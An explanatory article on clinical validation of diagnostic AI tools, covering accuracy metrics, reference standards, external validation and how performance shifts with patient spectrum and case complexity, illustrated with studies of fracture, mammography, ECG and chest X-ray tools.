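# Clinical Validation of Diagnostic AI across Patient Subgroups, Body Types and Case Complexity

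## What a validation study of a diagnostic AI measures

A diagnostic AI is software that takes patient data, such as an image, an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) or a case history, and outputs a finding, a diagnosis or a probability of disease. Developers have built such tools to detect broken bones on CT scans, cancers on mammograms and heart attacks on ECGs. In a validation study, researchers run the tool on data from patients whose condition they have established by other means, and count how often the tool's output matches that condition. Doctors and buyers usually see the result as one or two percentages.

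Most of these tools are trained on labelled cases. Developers collect scans, and radiologists mark where the fractures are. The software starts as a long formula with many adjustable numbers. A training program feeds in a scan, compares the formula's output with the radiologists' marks, adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the two closer, and repeats this many thousands of times. The trained formula then gives each new scan a score, commonly between 0 and 1. A higher score means a closer match to the scans labelled as having a fracture. The training set can be small. *Towards Automated Spine Fracture Detection on Whole-Body CT of Polytraumatized Patients* describes an algorithm whose first version was trained on 195 CTs, on which four radiologists had marked 454 neck fractures by hand. That version found 87.2% of neck fractures, with an average of 3.5 false alarms per case.

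### Counting the errors

A score of 0.62 does not tell a doctor what to do. Someone has to fix a threshold, the score above which the AI calls a case positive. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 people have a CT of the spine after a fall, and that 100 of them have a fracture. The same software, at three thresholds, might give these counts:

| Threshold | Fracture, flagged | Fracture, missed | No fracture, flagged | No fracture, cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
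|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 | 8 | 135 | 765 | 92% | 85% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 80% | 95% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 891 | 60% | 99% | 87% |

In the middle row, 100 patients have a fracture and 900 do not. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test flags, here 80 of 100. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the test clears, here 855 of 900. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not have it, here 855 of 875, or about 98%.

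When the threshold is lowered from 0.5 to 0.3, the software finds 12 more fractures but adds 90 false alarms. Raising it to 0.8 removes 36 false alarms but doubles the missed fractures from 20 to 40. The software is identical in all three rows. Some tools use two thresholds on one scan. *Development and multi-center validation of a software program, Ofeye 3.0* describes a program that first looks for a fractured vertebra with a high score, 0.8 for example, and if it finds one, searches the rest of the image at a lower threshold such as 0.5.

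A doctor looking at a flagged scan would want to know the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the sensitivity and specificity stay as they are in the middle row but only 20 of the 1,000 people have a fracture, the AI flags 16 of them and 49 people who have none, and the positive predictive value drops from 64% to 25%. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), includes two studies of rib fractures that show the same effect. Their specificities were similar, at 85% and 88%. A flag was right 19.5% of the time in the first study, where 3.9% of patients had a fracture, and 86% of the time in the second, where half did, even though the second tool was less sensitive. Sensitivity and specificity are not calculated from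 prevalence, but they too can shift when the mix of patients changes, which is called the spectrum effect.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the AI scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The invented group contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the patient with the fracture has the higher score in 84,600 of them, the AUROC is 0.94. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

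AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether the probabilities themselves are accurate. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC in their data was 0.91. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against the more extensive operation that a cancer requires.

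Where to set the threshold is a medical question. The extensive operation is worthwhile when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*H*, where *p* is the probability of cancer, *B* is the operation's benefit to a woman who has cancer, and *H* is its harm to a woman who does not. The expected benefit and harm balance when *B*/*H* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. Using a 10% threshold, which experts often recommend for ADNEX, therefore means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations to treat one cancer correctly. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries would accept thresholds from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations per cancer) to 40% (three for every two cancers). This reasoning also requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the women it gives a 10% risk turn out to have cancer.

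### What counts as the truth

All of these figures depend on the reference standard, the method a study uses to decide who has the disease. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015) defines it as the best available method, which need not be free of error. For fractures on CT, it is commonly a radiologist's written report or the agreed reading of several radiologists. If the radiologists miss a fracture, the study counts an AI's correct detection of it as a false positive. Husarek and colleagues judged the reference standard inadequate in 25 of their 44 studies.

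The choice of which cancers to count can change a result substantially. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography AI on stored images from 115,973 women in the British screening programme. The study counted every cancer that appeared over 39 months: 876 found at the original screening, 336 found between screenings, and 789 found at the next round. The AI's sensitivity was 0.541 for all these cancers and 0.913 for those found at the original screening. The longer follow-up added cancers that were harder to see on the original mammogram, or perhaps not yet present, and the AI flagged only a quarter of them. The first human reader's sensitivity over the full follow-up was lower than the AI's, at 0.437. A sensitivity of 54% therefore doesn't indicate a bad tool here, and comparing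 it with 91% from another study requires knowing what each study counted as a cancer.

### Old data, new hospitals and live patients

A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit chance associations in its training data, such as one that appears in only a few dozen patients. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it makes testing a model on its training cases nearly useless. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, demonstrated this with data on 20,207 trauma patients. They built models to predict death from 14 items, ten of which were pure noise. With all the data, the AUROC was 0.815. When they built models on small samples and tested each on the same patients, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average much too high.

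Internal validation is meant to correct for this within the same population. The simplest method is to set aside a random part of the data before training and test on it. Collins and colleagues object to calling the set-aside part "independent", since both parts come from one source. They share the same scanners, referral habits and radiologists who wrote the labels. A researcher can also repeat the split until one gives a flattering result.

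External validation means testing a model on patients from places or periods that did not supply its development data. *Cross-validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture classification and localization* tested an X-ray tool trained on Indian data in Dutch patients, where its sensitivity and specificity were both 87.1%. Other tools perform worse on outside data. One, listed in a table in *SpineMAE*, won a competition for finding neck fractures on CT. Its sensitivity was similar on the competition's cases (0.85) and an outside set (0.86), but its specificity fell from 0.94 to 0.70, so it wrongly flagged 30 of every 100 patients without a fracture instead of 6. Even a good result on one outside set does not show that a model will work elsewhere, because performance varies between places and periods. Collins and colleagues consider it misleading to call a model "validated" merely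 because it has undergone a validation study.

Studies also differ in when their data are collected. A retrospective study uses stored cases, while a prospective study plans its data collection first and then tests the tool on patients as they arrive. In a "silent" prospective study, the AI runs in the clinic but the people giving care never act on its output. Other prospective studies let doctors use the output, and a randomised trial compares their patients with others treated without it. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Far more of them reported technical measures such as AUROC than checked the AI's output against what was clinically true. By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,357 AI devices, and researchers could link only 2.5% of them to a registered prospective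 trial, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

The silent phase of the mammography study showed that a threshold set on stored images can flag too many new patients. The developers had used older images to set a threshold for each of two London screening services. (A companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used 10,000 cases per centre for this step.) When the AI ran on new patients in 2023 and 2024, it ranked them as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both phases. But it marked 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Kelly and colleagues had to raise the threshold after about two weeks. To explain the difference, they point to newer mammography machines and other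 changes since 2016.

Pooled figures suggest a larger gap elsewhere, though they are harder to interpret. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* (Gaelzer, Batista and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity for heart attacks of 92.3% in retrospective studies and 66.2% in prospective ones. The two groups of studies tested different tools and may also have included different kinds of heart attack. The latter alone could produce such a gap, since sensitivity was 94.4% for heart attacks with a characteristic rise in one segment of the tracing and 65.0% for those without it.

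### Are commercial fracture tools worse?

The CT fracture meta-analysis by Husarek and colleagues, which covers 44 studies and 246,951 patients, has the same difficulty. Pooled sensitivity was 0.77 for commercial tools, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 0.67 to 0.84, and 0.88 for non-commercial tools (0.83 to 0.92). Specificity was nearly equal, at 0.93 and 0.92. From these figures, hospitals appear to be buying the weaker software, and the reviewers write that commercial products tend to underperform.

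Sensitivity was eleven points lower for commercial tools than for non-commercial ones, but it would not be safe to conclude from these numbers that commercial tools are worse. The reviewers classed all tests of commercial tools as external, because companies had built the software and other people tested it. The non-commercial group mixed external tests with internal ones. Across the review, sensitivity was 0.94 on internal data and 0.85 on external data, a gap of nine points. Much of the eleven-point gap could therefore reflect where the test scans came from. It is impossible to say how much, since the external group also includes the commercial results, which lower its average.

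Body region also confounds the comparison between commercial products and research algorithms. The three commercial products with separate results in the review all detect spinal fractures, for which pooled sensitivity was 0.82, compared with 0.90 for skull fractures and 0.92 for rib fractures. When a paper reported several algorithms, the reviewers used the most accurate one, which favours research groups that test many models over a company with one product.

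Sensitivity can also vary between studies of the same company's software. Two of the studies tested neck-fracture software from Aidoc. In one it flagged 67 of 122 patients with a fracture (55%), and in the other 109 of 143 (76%). That 21-point difference is larger than the gap between commercial and non-commercial tools. The reviewers did not test the gap between the two categories statistically. The confidence intervals barely overlap, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the gap, but ruling out chance would not rule out the other explanations. To find out whether commercial tools are worse, a study would need to run both kinds of tool on the same scans and judge them against the same reference standard.

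Even that contest would produce averages over the patients in it, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. The doctor reasons that because the tool was accurate in the study, it will be accurate for this patient. That follows only if the study patients resemble this one in the ways that affect how likely the tool is to be wrong.

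## Why accuracy depends on which patients are tested

Two groups of patients with the same disease can differ in how advanced it is and in what other conditions they have. The range and proportions of these characteristics in a group are its patient spectrum, or case mix. When the spectrum changes, a test's sensitivity and specificity usually change too, even if the test itself does not.

Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978) that a study needs a broad range of patients with the disease and a broad range without it. If either group is too narrow, the test can look better than it is, both at confirming the disease and at ruling it out. Their two examples were tests that had seemed promising at first and then disappointed doctors. One measured carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some cancers release into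 the blood, and the other used a dye called nitro-blue tetrazolium to test for bacterial infection.

### Patients near the cut-off

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, say the effect arises because many diseases lie on a continuum from clearly absent to clearly present, and every test has some error. Diabetes, for example, begins at a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L. Suppose a laboratory's readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L (an invented figure). A person whose true value is 7.1 has diabetes, but 42% of readings will fall below 7.0 and miss it. At a true value of 8.0, about 2% of readings will miss it, and at 9.0 almost none will, although the laboratory is equally precise for all three people.

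A study's sensitivity is therefore an average over the sick people who happen to be in it:

sensitivity = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …

Here *w* is the share of diseased patients at a given severity, and *s* is the chance that the test flags them. If half the diabetics in a study have a true value of 7.1 and half have 8.0, sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.98, or 78%. If nine in ten have 8.0 instead, sensitivity is 94%. Specificity is the same kind of average over people without the disease. It also depends on their other illnesses, because few markers respond to only one disease. B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker of heart failure, also rises in kidney disease, so a control group without kidney patients will produce fewer false alarms than a hospital ward.

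Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) explain in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* that a study overstates sensitivity when it recruits the "sickest of the sick" and overstates specificity when it compares them with the "wellest of the well".

The spectrum effect changes a test's sensitivity and specificity. People easily confuse it with the effect of prevalence on positive predictive value, which occurs even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

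Accuracy can depend on which patients are tested even without overfitting. A blood test that involves no trained model cannot overfit, but it will still miss more mild disease than severe disease. An AI can also do well on held-out patients and worse in the clinic, because the held-out patients came from the same clear-cut group as the training patients. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a 2026 review, describes how this usually happens: developers use well-characterised cases and healthy controls, but the patients seen in the clinic will be those whose diagnosis is still in doubt.

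### Two simulations and a doctor's choice

Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a test to see how large the effect can be. The test measures a trait with some error, and a true value of 7 or more means disease. In their first simulation, all true values came from one bell-shaped curve, which they shifted up or down to change the prevalence. As prevalence falls, a larger share of people with the disease have true values just above 7, so sensitivity drops. A larger share of people without it have true values well below 7, so specificity rises. Sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30%.

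In the second simulation the curve has two humps, one for healthy people and one for sick people, with few people in between. A study can produce this shape by recruiting its cases in a hospital and its controls in the community. When 20% of people have the disease in both simulations, sensitivity and specificity are 85% and 95% with one hump, and 98% and 99% with two. A positive result would be right 81% of the time in the first population and 96% in the second. Because prevalence is the same, the whole difference comes from how many people are near the cut-off.

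Usher-Smith and colleagues also give the example of an imaginary family doctor, Dr B, who is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats. One report compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. Another tested the general population and found 72% and 92%. About 10% of Dr B's own patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection. For 1,000 such patients, Dr B would expect 97 true positives and 27 false positives based on the first report, so a positive result would be right 78% of the time. Based on the second, Dr B would expect 72 of each, so a positive result would be right 50% of the time.

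In the first report's sample, where 40% of people were infected, a positive result would have been right about 96% of the time. A careful doctor would correct that for the lower prevalence and arrive at 78%. The further drop to 50% comes from the spectrum of patients, which adjusting for prevalence will not reveal. Dr B has to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics. On the second set of figures, half the patients treated because of a positive test would have no bacterial infection.

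In practice, a test's sensitivity and specificity sometimes vary with how common the disease is. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity.

### An AI trained on the extremes

Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*, looked for the effect at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, in an AI trained to recognise severe aortic stenosis from an ECG alone. Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Doctors grade it as mild, moderate or severe with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. A blood speed through the valve of 4 metres per second or more indicates severe stenosis, and a speed between 3 and 4 indicates moderate stenosis.

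The data came from 258,607 adults who had both an ECG and an echocardiogram within 180 days. The researchers used half of the patients for training, a tenth for setting the threshold and the rest for testing. They trained one AI on the full range of patients to distinguish severe stenosis from everything else, including moderate cases. They trained a second AI to distinguish severe stenosis from no stenosis, after removing mild and moderate cases and everyone with a leaking aortic valve or a leaking or narrowed mitral valve. They then tested each AI on both the full range of patients and the narrower group.

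| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole spectrum | Whole spectrum | 0.87 | 80% | 81% |
| Extremes | Extremes | 0.91 | 84% | 84% |
| Extremes | Whole spectrum | 0.86 | 83% | 73% |
| Whole spectrum | Extremes | 0.88 | – | – |

The AI trained on the extremes looks better in the first two rows, but it is no better than the whole-spectrum AI when both are tested on the same patients. Its false alarms rise from 16 to 27 per 100 patients without severe stenosis when the test includes intermediate patients. Training set size does not explain the gap between the first two rows, because the whole-spectrum AI still scored 0.87 when Tseng and colleagues cut its training data to the same size as the other AI's.

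The last row is harder to interpret. Tseng and colleagues argue that the whole-spectrum AI did no worse on other patients, so the loss in the third row must come from the narrow spectrum. But if the extreme patients are easier to diagnose, the whole-spectrum AI should have done clearly better on them than on its own patients. Its AUROC on the extreme patients was 0.88, and the paper gives its AUROC on its own patients as 0.87 in one place and 0.88 in another. An AI's accuracy evidently depends on the patients it was trained on as well as the patients it is tested on.

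Mild and moderate stenosis cannot explain all of the lost specificity, either. Those patients made up fewer than 10% of the test patients without severe stenosis. Even if the AI had wrongly flagged all of them, specificity would have fallen from 84% to 76%, but it fell to 73%. The patients with other valve diseases, whom the researchers had also removed, must have caused some of the extra false alarms. Excluding patients with other diseases from a control group can therefore also inflate specificity.

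Tseng and colleagues call the effect modest in this example, which is fair because an AUROC of 0.86 is still useful. The loss might be larger where intermediate patients are more common than they were at the Mayo Clinic.

### The same kind of tool in other hospitals

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection*, tested a related Mayo AI, which detects moderate or severe stenosis, on 5,425 patients aged 60 or over at a Korean hospital. The AUROC was 0.85, the same as at the Mayo Clinic. Saito, Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model Using Phonocardiogram and Single‐Lead ECG*, tested a different tool, which analyses eight seconds of heart sounds together with a single-lead ECG. In 951 patients at three Japanese hospitals, its AUROC was 0.963, with a sensitivity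 of 92.9% and a specificity of 87.9%.

Both studies give enough detail to work out how many patients the AI flagged at each grade of disease:

| Stenosis on the echocardiogram | Flagged, Kim and colleagues | Flagged, Saito and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,353 of 3,997 (34%) | 84 of 838 (10%) |
| Mild | 177 of 333 (53%) | 23 of 43 (53%) |
| Moderate | 393 of 552 (71%) | 40 of 44 (91%) |
| Severe | 512 of 543 (94%) | 25 of 26 (96%) |

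Both tools flagged a larger share of patients as stenosis became more severe. Both studies count mild stenosis as negative, but each tool flagged just over half of the patients who had it. The Japanese tool's specificity of 87.9% depends on how few of the negative patients had mild stenosis, about one in twenty. If one in four had it, the same tool at the same threshold would have a specificity of 79%. Of the five positive patients the tool missed, three were on the border between mild and moderate disease.

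Severity does not fully explain these results. The Korean controls appeared very healthy according to their records. Only 4% had a diagnosis of high blood pressure, compared with 73% of the patients with stenosis. This should have raised specificity, but it was 65%, compared with 74% at the Mayo Clinic. Kim and colleagues suggest that other conditions with similar ECG patterns were more common in their hospital, but this is hard to reconcile with so few recorded illnesses among the controls. Something else about the patients or the recordings must have differed.

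All the Japanese patients already had an appointment for an echocardiogram, but the tool is meant to help doctors decide who needs one. Kothamasu, Sultana and Turaka (2026), in a letter published under the same title, calculate that if 3% of patients had moderate or severe stenosis, about four in five positive results would be false. Their calculation changes only the prevalence. Among patients not yet referred, those with stenosis would probably also have milder disease and those without it would probably be healthier, so sensitivity would probably fall and specificity might rise.

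One study, *Validation and longitudinal trajectory analysis of an AI-based ECG model* (Segar, Lambeth and colleagues, 2026), did test a tool in the community, on 3,632 Americans with no known cardiovascular disease. The tool had been trained on a balanced set of people with and without stenosis. Its AUROC was 0.79, and its sensitivity and specificity were both 75%. Only 1.4% of positive results were correct, because just 16 people had moderate or severe stenosis. With so few cases, the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 51% to 90%, too wide to show how far the tool falls short of tools tested in hospitals.

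The false alarms in that study were not all random errors. The median score was 0.52 in people with normal valves, 0.62 in mild stenosis and 0.74 in moderate or severe stenosis. Over about the next six years, people with a false alarm were about four times as likely to be admitted to hospital with moderate or severe stenosis as people whom the tool had correctly cleared. Some of them were presumably further along the continuum when tested, but still below the cutoff doctors had set for diagnosis.

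In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested EchoNext-Mini, a publicly released ECG model from a New York hospital, on 45,878 patients from a Boston hospital. Its AUROC for aortic stenosis fell from 0.859 to 0.783. Prevalence can be ruled out as the cause, because almost the same share of patients had the condition at both hospitals (5.3% and 5.1%). The model's overall score for any structural heart disease had a higher AUROC among outpatients (0.796) than among patients on wards and in intensive care (0.773). Otabor and colleagues consider case mix the more likely explanation for this gap between care settings. That seems plausible, but for the fall between hospitals they could not separate the effect of case mix from that of everything else that differs between New York and Boston.

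### Is it a bias?

For a long time, this variation in accuracy between patient groups was usually called "spectrum bias". In *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, Mulherin and Miller (2002) argued that a test isn't biased just because it performs differently in different patients, provided that researchers analyse the groups separately. They proposed the term "spectrum effect", which Usher-Smith and colleagues also prefer because the variation is inherent in tests.

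Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, keep both terms and use the likelihood ratio to distinguish them. For a positive result, this ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), or how many times more often a positive result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Sensitivity and specificity can shift in opposite directions between patient groups while the ratio stays roughly the same, so a doctor would draw much the same conclusion from a positive result. Elie and Coste call this a spectrum effect. If the ratio also changes, a doctor who uses the wrong group's figures gets the probability of disease wrong, and they call this a spectrum bias.

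Their data on the cervical smear test, from 1,781 women, show how much accuracy can differ between patient groups. Among women attending for routine screening, the test had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 12 for a positive result. Among women referred to a clinic after an earlier abnormal smear, sensitivity was 93% and specificity 60%, which gives a ratio of 2.3. About 5% of the screened women had the disease, so a positive smear meant they had roughly a 40% chance of having it. Someone using the referral clinic's figures would have calculated 12%. Here the selected group made the test look less informative, so selecting patients does not always make a test look better.

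Part of that difference arose because the people reading the smears knew each woman's history. When pathologists reread the slides without the history, the ratios moved closer together, to 9.0 and 3.9, and the setting no longer had an independent effect on them. An AI might have the same problem if it receives the referral note along with the image, but not if it receives only the image.

The disagreement over the name is mostly verbal, but it does distinguish two situations that need different remedies. If a study includes mild, moderate and severe cases but reports only one average, the data are sound and the results can be reported separately by severity. Mulherin and Miller recommend this, but note that the number of patients limits how finely the results can be divided. If a study never recruited patients with intermediate cases, no analysis can replace the missing data. Tseng and colleagues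 could measure what was missed by testing only the extreme cases because they had data on the other patients, and could not have done so otherwise.

Researchers can address the problem of missing patients by changing how they recruit. In a case-control study, they recruit people with the disease and people without it separately, which tends to leave out those whose diagnosis was uncertain. In a cross-sectional study, they recruit everyone who arrives with, say, chest pain, and find out afterwards who has the disease. *Tips for learners of evidence-based medicine* explains that the second design is preferable because doctors need the test for patients whose diagnosis is in doubt, not for those in whom the disease is obvious or so unlikely that no one seriously considers it.

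Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend two separate cohorts with a wide range of disease, one for developing the test and one for evaluating it. Where only a case-control study is feasible, they want its participants to resemble the intended patients as closely as possible. Such a study can be the only practical option when a disease is rare. The American community study found moderate or severe stenosis in only 16 of 3,632 people. At that prevalence, a cross-sectional study would need tens of thousands of participants to measure sensitivity precisely.

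### When rankings hold and probabilities fail

Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, uses the direction of causation to work out which measure of performance should worsen when the case mix changes. In diagnosis, the disease causes the findings, as when a blocked artery changes the ECG. In prognosis, the findings come first and help to cause the outcome, as when age and cholesterol contribute to a later heart attack. Van Amsterdam defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the mechanism that leads from cause to effect stays the same.

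Discrimination (sensitivity, specificity and AUROC) depends on P(*X*|*Y*), the distribution of findings *X* among people with and without the disease *Y*. Calibration depends on P(*Y*|*X*), the probability of disease given the findings. In diagnosis, a new case mix changes how many people have the disease but not P(*X*|*Y*), so the AI ranks patients as well as before but its probabilities become inaccurate. In prognosis, a new case mix changes how many people have each set of findings but not P(*Y*|*X*), so a well-calibrated model stays calibrated while its AUROC changes.

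Van Amsterdam's simulation uses a screening setting in which 20% of people have the disease and a hospital in which 50% do. Suppose a diagnostic model built for screening correctly gives a person a 50% probability of disease. Before any findings, the odds of disease are 1 to 4 in screening and 1 to 1 in the hospital, which is four times as high. A hospital patient with the same findings therefore has odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. The model still outputs 50%, so someone has to recalibrate it for the hospital.

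On this account, sensitivity and specificity should not change when a diagnostic AI moves to a new hospital, which seems to contradict the spectrum effect. The conflict comes from treating the disease as either present or absent. If "moderate or severe stenosis" covers a range, a new hospital can have the same number of cases but more of them moderate. The findings among people with the disease, P(*X*|*Y*), then change, and sensitivity changes with them. Van Amsterdam acknowledges this limitation and cites the spectrum effect. The account is best read as describing what happens when the number of sick people changes but the kinds of sick and healthy people stay the same.

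The evidence for this theory is thin for diagnostic models. Van Amsterdam compared the original and later AUROCs of cardiovascular models and found that the changes varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, which fits the theory. But only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies concerned diagnosis, and none of the data covered calibration.

A model can also be poorly calibrated for reasons unrelated to case mix. EchoNext-Mini gave patients in Boston an average probability of 40% for aortic stenosis, but only 5% had it. Otabor and colleagues found nearly the same overestimate on the model's own test set from New York, so the problem was in the released model. They largely corrected the overestimate by shifting every score according to how common the disease had been in the training data. The shift did not change how the model ranked patients, so its AUROC remained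 lower in Boston.

Van Amsterdam cautions that a diagnostic AI may keep both its AUROC and its calibration at a second hospital only because the two hospitals have the same kind of patients. An AUROC that holds while calibration shifts is stronger evidence that the tool is robust, because then the case mix did change.

### Patients whom the study leaves out

A study that recruits every patient who arrives can still end up with a narrow spectrum if it excludes some of them before the analysis. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 100 patients have a fracture, and that the radiologists who set the reference standard agree at once on 80 of them and disagree at first on the other 20. The AI detects the fracture in 95% of the first group and half of the second. If the researchers exclude the disputed scans for lack of a firm answer, they report a sensitivity of 95%, when it would be 86%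 with all the patients included. Kohn and colleagues describe the same mechanism for unclear results of the test itself, where exclusion raises both sensitivity and specificity.

Even the "whole spectrum" of patients at the Mayo Clinic had gaps of this kind. Tseng and colleagues excluded patients with pacemakers, artificial valves or earlier heart surgery, and those whose echocardiogram measurements disagreed with the doctor's written conclusion. Such disagreement is most likely near the border between two grades, where the AI would also have had the most trouble. These and more routine exclusions, such as too long an interval between the ECG and the echocardiogram, reduced the sample from 480,340 patients who had had both tests to 258,607.

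Selecting for image quality can narrow the spectrum of patients in the same way. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, datasets assembled by vendors may contain more obvious disease than a screening programme would encounter, and images taken under better conditions. X-rays are often blurred because of the patient's condition, such as breathlessness or being unable to stand, so discarding blurred images also removes sick patients from the study.

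Some exclusions are harmless. *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a 2025 protocol for testing an AI on prostate biopsies, reports that some slides were missing because hospitals discard them after about ten years. This is unrelated to how hard a slide is to read, so the loss shrinks the sample without making it easier. One of the protocol's two patient groups, however, has mainly lower-grade cancers, which the protocol acknowledges as a limitation.

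Exclusions can also follow from the tool's intended use. Segar and colleagues excluded people with a previous heart attack, earlier heart surgery or a thickened left ventricle, in line with the use described in the tool's FDA breakthrough designation. These exclusions are legitimate, but aortic stenosis itself thickens the left ventricle, because the heart has to push blood through a narrower opening. The thickening also alters the ECG, which is one reason an AI can detect stenosis from it. The study's 75% sensitivity therefore does not apply to patients with a thickened ventricle, who probably include many of those with the most advanced stenosis.

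## Complex cases: several findings, small lesions and mixed disorders

Patients excluded from studies often have complicated cases. Case complexity means the features that make a case harder to diagnose, but researchers use "complex" to describe quite different features.

Some cases are complex because the patient has many findings at once. A chest X-ray from intensive care might show fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart, old scars and a pacemaker, all easy for a radiologist to see. Other cases are complex because the one finding that matters is small or faint, such as a 4-millimetre nodule in an otherwise normal lung. Doctors also call a case complex when experts struggle with it. A rare disease can cause this difficulty even if its abnormalities are few, large and obvious.

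A tool may perform well on cases with many findings but miss faint ones, or the reverse, so a result for "complex cases" means little unless readers know how the researchers chose them. Researchers can count findings and measure lesions, but how hard a case is for experts depends on which experts read it, and the same case may not be hard for software.

### Four chest X-ray tools in Danish hospitals

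Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease*, tested four products on chest X-rays from 2,040 adults with a median age of 72. The study included consecutive patients from four Danish hospitals in January 2020, so they were not selected for being clear-cut cases. The products were Annalise Enterprise CXR, SmartUrgences, ChestEye and AI-Rad Companion, according to Healio's *AI tools result in more false-positive findings on chest X-rays vs. radiologists* (2023).

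The study covered three findings: airspace disease, in which fluid or cells fill the lung's air sacs, as in pneumonia; pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall; and pleural effusion, which is fluid in the same place. Two chest radiologists labelled each film, and a third joined them when they disagreed. The radiologists could consult the patient's earlier and later scans. At least one of the three findings was present in 669 patients (32.8%).

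Each range below runs from the worst tool to the best. The last two columns give the share of patients without the finding who got a false positive, for the tools and for the reports hospital radiologists wrote at the time.

| Finding | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity, no or one finding on the film | Specificity, four or more findings | False alarms, tools | False alarms, reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
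| Airspace disease | 393 | 72–91% | 85–96% | 27–69% | 13.7–36.9% | 11.6% |
| Pneumothorax | 78 | 63–90% | 99–100% | 96–99% | 0.4–2.4% | 0.2% |
| Pleural effusion | 365 | 62–95% | 95–100% | 65–92% | 7.7–16.4% | 4.2% |

On films with four or more findings, the worst tool for airspace disease falsely flagged nearly three in four patients who didn't have it. The AUROC for airspace disease, 0.83 to 0.88 over all films, doesn't reflect this false-positive rate. Over the whole study, 37% to 55% of flags for airspace disease were correct.

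The tools made the opposite error with small and faint findings, which they often missed. They found 33 to 61% of vague airspace disease and 9 to 94% of small pneumothoraces and effusions, compared with 81 to 100% of larger findings. All four tools misread one film that would count as a simple case by its number of findings. It came from a 31-year-old woman with a month-long cough and showed a faint shadow beside the heart.

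The tools missed disease about as often as the radiologists' reports did, so their main weakness was flagging disease in people who didn't have it. Plesner told Healio that no tool had both the lowest rate of misses and the lowest rate of false alarms. Some of the differences between products therefore probably come from where each company set its threshold.

These figures come from product versions available in 2023 or earlier. A hospital buying one of these products now would get a later version, and the Danish results cannot show whether that version still loses specificity on X-rays with several findings.

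### Why extra findings cause errors

One abnormality can look like another. *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, includes some of the Danish films. A 71-year-old man had scarring in both lungs, which all four tools classified as airspace disease. They also identified a skin fold on a 78-year-old man as a pneumothorax. In a 72-year-old man with long-standing rounding of the corner between the diaphragm and the ribs, the tools reported an effusion that a CT scan ruled out. The radiologists' reports were correct for all three patients.

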